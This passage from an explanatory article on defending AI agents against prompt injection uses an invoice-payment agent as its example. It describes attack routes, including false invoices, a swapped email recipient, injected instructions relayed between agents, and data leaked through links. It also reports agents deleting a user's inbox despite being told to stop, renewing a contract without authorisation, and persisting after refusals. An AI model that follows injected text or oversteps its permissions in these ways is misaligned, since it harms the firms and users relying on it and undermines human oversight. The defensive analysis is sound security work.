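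Greater capability alone doesn't seem to be enough. In Anthropic's browsing test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, which is from the company's most powerful line of models, and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5. Specific training against injections probably matters more than general intelligence, at least for now.

A model's 0.2% cannot be compared directly with the roughly 10% of hospital staff who clicked on a typical phishing test, because a click is not a payment and the lures were different. A fair test would give employees and agents the same job, the same permissions and the same mixture of genuine and false requests. Attackers would need time to tailor their attacks to each group, because text that misleads a model may look absurd to a clerk. The testers should count completed harmful actions and use scenarios that played no part in training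 the model. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds, they would need about 3,000 attacks, all of which fail and which are independent rather than rewordings of one trick.

The test also has to measure how much genuine work gets done, because a clerk could avoid paying false invoices by rejecting every invoice. Help Net Security reports that, in one comparison, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the Waterloo team's defence. But PromptGuard discarded whole documents that the agent needed, and the agent finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time.

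AI agents could be fooled much less often than staff on average and still leave a firm with a larger worst case. If each of a firm's 500 employees has a 1% chance of being fooled by a false email, the email fools five of them on average. Suppose instead that copies of one agent handle the 500 mailboxes, and that only one false email in 500 works on the agent but works on every copy. The average falls to one victim per email, but an attacker who finds the right email gets all 500 mailboxes. Test results should therefore also include how many copies a single successful text can affect.

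## Applying the controls to AI agents

Suppose the 500-person firm buys an AI agent to read suppliers' emails and prepare payments. To get it working quickly, the IT department gives it a payments clerk's login and a web browser. A supervisor releases each payment by pressing a button under a summary the agent has written. Anyone who gets a prompt injection past the model can then do whatever the clerk could do, and can also control the summary the supervisor reads.

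The firm can redesign the agent with the controls it would want for a person in the same job.

| | First version | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The clerk's login | Its own account, which records whom it is working for |
| Permissions | Everything the clerk can do, all day | Read one invoice and prepare one payment, for 15 minutes |
| Payees | Any account number it enters | Suppliers already on file |
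| Spending | £10,000 a payment, with no daily cap | £10,000 a payment, and £40,000 a day across all copies |
| Its own settings | It can edit them | It cannot edit them |
| Web browser | Yes | No |
| Outgoing email | Any text, to anyone | Fixed templates, to addresses on file |
| Release of payments | A button under the agent's summary | A page in the payment system that shows the firm's own records |

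### Identity, permissions and limits

If the agent uses the clerk's login, the audit trail will show that she prepared every payment, and the firm can't suspend the agent without suspending her. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends giving each agent an identity separate from the person it works for. It also recommends short-lived credentials for a single task, stored where the model can't read them, which means an injected email can't make the model reveal them.

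In the redesign, the payment system issues a credential that covers one invoice and expires after 15 minutes. Text hidden in that invoice can affect that payment but not the rest of the day's work. Hardy wanted the Tymshare compiler's permissions to be similarly narrow.

The agent identifies a supplier by its reference number, and the payment system looks up the bank account. In the chair fraud, the agent would have had nowhere to enter the criminal's account number. It could only have forwarded the email to the two colleagues who maintain the supplier file, so the firm would still depend on one of them phoning the supplier.

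The payment system has to enforce the caps, because a limit written into the agent's instructions is just more text for the model to read. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. With an enforced cap of £40,000 a day and three days to detection, exposure is at most £120,000 even without a hold, and all of it would go to genuine suppliers.

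These limits offer little protection if the agent can change them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which coding agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need the user's approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an agent could otherwise alter its own permission settings. A payments agent never needs to edit its settings, so the firm can block such edits entirely.

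An agent can also stay within every limit and still do something nobody authorised. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The firm allows payments of that size to that vendor, but renewing also means signing a contract, which nobody authorised. A credential tied to an approved invoice would block the renewal, because no invoice for it exists yet.

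### Source–sink analysis

Source–sink analysis is a way to find dangerous combinations in a design. OpenAI defines a source as a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both, so an agent that only displays summaries has no dangerous sink to exploit, and an agent with payment rights is safe from injection if no outsider can influence what it reads.

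The first version of the invoice agent has three sources (email text, attachments and websites) and four sinks (preparing payments, sending email, opening links and changing its settings). That makes 3 × 4 = 12 routes from an attacker's text to harm. Removing the browser and access to settings leaves 2 × 2 = 4 routes. The caps, the payee list and the email templates then limit what an attacker can achieve through those four.

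An agent can leak information by opening a link, because a web address can carry data. If an injection makes the agent add the firm's bank balance to the end of a link to a criminal's server and open it, the server records the balance.

OpenAI built a safeguard called Safe Url to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says that most attempts to extract information like this fail earlier because the model refuses, and it calls the remaining cases rare without giving a rate.

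Safe Url helps prevent confidential information from being sent out. It isn't meant to stop someone from paying a false invoice, since a payment to a criminal's account need not reveal anything confidential. It also can't correct a misleading summary, and when it asks for confirmation, it relies on the user to notice the problem.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar analysis into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

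- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The invoice agent needs all three because it reads suppliers' emails, uses the firm's payment records and prepares payments.

Meta suggests that an email agent could avoid property A by reading only messages from trusted senders. That would not have helped in the chair fraud, where the sender was a trusted supplier. The firm could instead limit property C by having the agent prepare payments that only a person can release.

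Meta says the rule is not a complete defence. It does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions, or less serious results of injection such as false information in an answer. A design that follows the rule can still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also counts properties by session, so an agent could read emails in one session and pay invoices in a new one. That separation achieves little if the second session starts by reading the first one's notes.

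### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) takes the separation further, without trying to make the model better at spotting injections. Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to prepare payment for the chair company's latest invoice. A simplified plan might be:

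```
email  = read_email(invoice_2041)
amount = quarantined_model("Find the total due", email)
prepare_payment(supplier_317, amount)
```

1. **Plan.** A "privileged" model sees the clerk's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes the plan as a short program.
2. **Read.** Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email. A separate "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the total. It has no tools, and the privileged model never sees the text.
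3. **Tag.** The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The amount inherits the email's label because it came from the email.
4. **Check.** Before each tool runs, the interpreter applies the firm's rules to the labelled values. One rule might be that an account number must never come from an email.

If the email contains an instruction to send the supplier list to a consultant, the program will not send the list because it has no step that does so. The injection can still make the quarantined model return the wrong total.

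Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains why the labels are necessary. The CaMeL paper identified a flaw in the two-model design he had proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An injection in the notes can't add a step to the agent's plan, but it can replace Bob's address with the attacker's, so the agent sends the document to the attacker. CaMeL can detect this because the address is labelled as coming from an untrusted file.

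### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging, plus injections planted in what the agent reads. CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while keeping task performance comparable.

Later reruns confirm the security but found a much higher cost.

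- *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run over the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own defence completed 59 and let a few attacks through.
- Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran the banking tasks. With its rules switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack and completed 18 of 48 runs. It completed about twice as many with the rules off, but then some attacks succeeded.

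Both papers promote a rival design, and adapting someone else's software may make it perform worse. Even so, strict rules blocked much legitimate work in both sets of results. One reason is that the privileged model has to write the whole program before it sees any data, so it can't adjust to anything unexpected in that data. Many real tasks also require data flows that the rules forbid.

The loss in task success seems to be smaller with better models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested multi-agent systems on a set of industrial tasks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using CaMeL's separation but none of its data rules. The separation lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

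### What later work found

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that several secure agents can form an insecure system. In their example, a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contains an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that reads the database and the agent in charge both follow their plans. But the agent in charge pastes the summary, which includes the injected instruction, into its request to a third agent. The third agent treats that request as coming from its user and sends the email.

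The same could happen if the firm used one agent to read invoices and another to pay them. The firm can prevent this by passing instructions and data through separate channels and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains text from a tool. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels. Two older models accounted for most of the successful attacks without CaMeL, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so the benchmark may be too easy for newer models.

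It is also hard to track perfectly where information goes. A program can reveal a secret without copying it, for example by sending an email only if the bank balance is above £100,000. CaMeL blocks that simple leak, but Garby and colleagues found a less obvious one, in which the secret determines whether the program skips a step. CaMeL does not label what the skipped step would have changed. They built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that it prevents this kind of leak. On the banking tasks, it completed about as many as CaMeL did with its rules off, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

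Those two successes matter most for a payments agent. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. In Garby and colleagues' view, information-flow rules can't prevent this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds a similar limit through formal analysis. When the agent's plan is fixed, an injection can't add an action, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan will use that answer.

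An agent that processes invoices has to use some of the information in them, but a criminal can exploit it if its rules accept everything. The firm therefore needs to check invoices against facts from other sources, such as the account number in the supplier file and the price on the purchase order.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can reliably meet this standard, so they describe six ways to build more limited agents. CaMeL is an example of one of these, "code-then-execute".

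| Pattern | How an invoice agent might use it | What a false invoice could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns a clerk's request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Nothing, but the model can't read invoices either |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of steps before opening any email | Change the details within a step, such as the amount |
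| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each invoice and may return only a number or a yes or no | Falsify the answer for that invoice |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools extracts the details, and a model with tools handles them without seeing them | Falsify the details |
| Code-then-execute | The agent writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Falsify the details, unless a rule catches it |
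| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Much the same as before, because this mainly protects against malicious text in the request |

Map-reduce suits invoices particularly well. A model reads each invoice and fills in three fields: the order number, the amount and the date. Ordinary software rejects anything in the amount field that isn't a number, so the field can't carry an instruction. The software then compares the amount with the purchase order and stops the payment if they differ.

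This design leaves the model few decisions. Many firms could probably use a model to read invoices and leave the rest to conventional payment software, which would be safer than an agent that chooses its own steps. An agent is more useful for unusual cases, such as a supplier disputing a part-delivery, but it can draft replies in those cases without being able to make payments.

### Why a second model is a weak second approver

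A firm might have a second model approve the agent's payments. Suppose each model accepts one false invoice in 100 when tested alone. If half the false invoices that the agent accepts also get past the reviewer, one in 200 will get past both, instead of the one in 10,000 expected if their errors were independent.

Errors are likely to overlap if the two share any of the following:

- The same model. Text that works on one copy will often work on another.
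- The same context. If the reviewer reads the agent's conversation, it also reads the injection.
- The same evidence. Even a completely different model can't tell from a false invoice alone that the bank account isn't the supplier's.

Using a model from another company helps with the first problem, and showing the reviewer only the proposed action helps with the second. The third requires evidence that the email's sender could not have written, such as the signed contract, the warehouse's delivery record or the log of a call to the supplier. Simple software can then do much of the comparison, and injected text has no effect on a program that only checks whether two numbers match.

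A reviewing model is still useful as an extra layer because it can flag odd combinations of circumstances that no rule covers. OpenAI recommends using one to suggest when a person should look, but says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. Willison argues more strongly that a filter which catches 99% of attacks fails as security because attackers will search for the other 1%. That is a good reason not to rely on the filter alone, though it still makes a successful attack harder to find.

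### How often people approve what agents ask

People are not automatically better reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve just as many if 97% of requests were harmless.

A test with planted commands is more informative. According to the software blog Hyrax, Anthropic showed testers 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 143 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Hightower (2026) gives the same overall figures. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The commands were also dangerous in themselves,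 unlike a payment to a criminal, which looks like any other payment.

In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in everyday tasks such as email and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another had a model review the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

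The group with rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with roughly 54% under the reviewing model and 60% for people who judged every action. This group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they usually approved the action. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan's results suggest that a rule helps only if it decides in advance how to handle a request, and that people left to write their own rules tend to leave the decision for later. An employer can set a central rule that the invoice agent may never add a payee, so that nobody has to judge such a request when busy.

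Unclear approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a program called "setup" doesn't show what the program contains.

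### Designing approvals that people will read

Suppose the agent handles 400 invoices a month and asks its supervisor for permission five times for each. The supervisor would get 2,000 requests a month, or about 100 every working day. If the payment system instead approves any invoice that matches its order and delivery record, is below the cap and goes to an account that hasn't changed recently, perhaps 20 exceptions remain. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take the supervisor less than two hours a month.

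*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The system rates an action's risk by how much harm it could do and whether it can be undone.

For each exception, the approval page should take its facts from the firm's own records:

| Fact on the page | Where it comes from |
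|---|---|
| Supplier and account number | The supplier file, with the date of the last change and the record of the phone call |
| Amount | The purchase order, with any difference from the invoice |
| Goods received | The warehouse's delivery record |
| Reason for asking | The rule that stopped the payment |

The supervisor should decide before seeing the agent's explanation, for the same reason that a second nurse should not see her colleague's answer first. If the agent drafts an email, the approval page should show the exact recipient and text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful reader could miss data hidden in invisible characters, so software should remove those characters before anyone approves the message.

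Asking people to approve the whole task may also work better than asking them to approve each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, and infers that they read plans more carefully. The difference could also arise because plans need changing more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting. For an invoice agent, the clerk could approve a list of the invoices to process that morning, and the payment system could refuse credentials for any others.

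A supervisor's refusal should end the agent's task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described refusing several requests while the agent kept trying other approaches. If the supervisor refuses a payment, the system should cancel the agent's credential for that invoice and pass the case to a clerk.

### Logs and reversible actions

An agent's audit trail needs the same items as a clerk's, plus some that identify the software. OpenAI's minimum list covers who started the task, the agent and the task, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals, and what actually changed. The firm should also record which model version was running, because an update may change how the agent responds to the same email.

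Those records should come from the payment system and the software around the model. A model's account of its own reasons may help an investigator, but a prompt injection could have shaped it. Logs should also distinguish attempts that a control blocked from actions that went through. If a control blocks ten attempts in one morning to pay an unknown account, the organisation loses no money, but somebody may be testing the agent.

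Storing full copies of every email in the log would make it a target for attackers. OpenAI suggests keeping references and details of decisions, and removing or hiding sensitive content. For payments, the firm could keep the original email in its mail archive, which few people can search, and put only the email's reference number and hash in the log.

Wherever possible, the agent's actions should be easy to undo. It can save a draft instead of sending an email, archive a message instead of deleting it, and prepare a payment that the bank holds until the next day. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints that let people restore an earlier state, so that they don't have to catch every mistake beforehand. Checkpoints can restore files and supplier records, but they can't undo the disclosure of information.

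Stopping an agent requires both ending its task and cancelling its credentials. Ending the task may leave a valid credential with another service, and cancelling the credential may not stop work already under way. The security team should be able to do both, and should practise before the agent handles real money.

### Official guidance in 2026

Official guidance specific to agents was still at an early stage in 2026. OpenAI's August guide refers readers to the AI Agent Standards Initiative, run by NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and to CAISI's summary of responses on agent security. The summary can inform a standard but is not itself a standard that firms can comply with. The guide also cites a proposal for how agents should prove their identity and authority online, which it describes as work in progress and not an agreed internet standard.

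OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for 2026. The list is closer to a ready-made checklist that firms can use for testing, but OWASP is not a regulator.

NIST's existing publications cover most of the controls the invoice agent needs, including zero trust, separation of duties and protected logs. Their requirements for accounts and permissions make sense whether a person or a program is using the account. But the firm still needs to find out whether its own agent stays within its limits. It can test this by sending the agent a false change of bank details from a test supplier's address and checking that the payment system refuses the new account even when the model treats the request as genuine.
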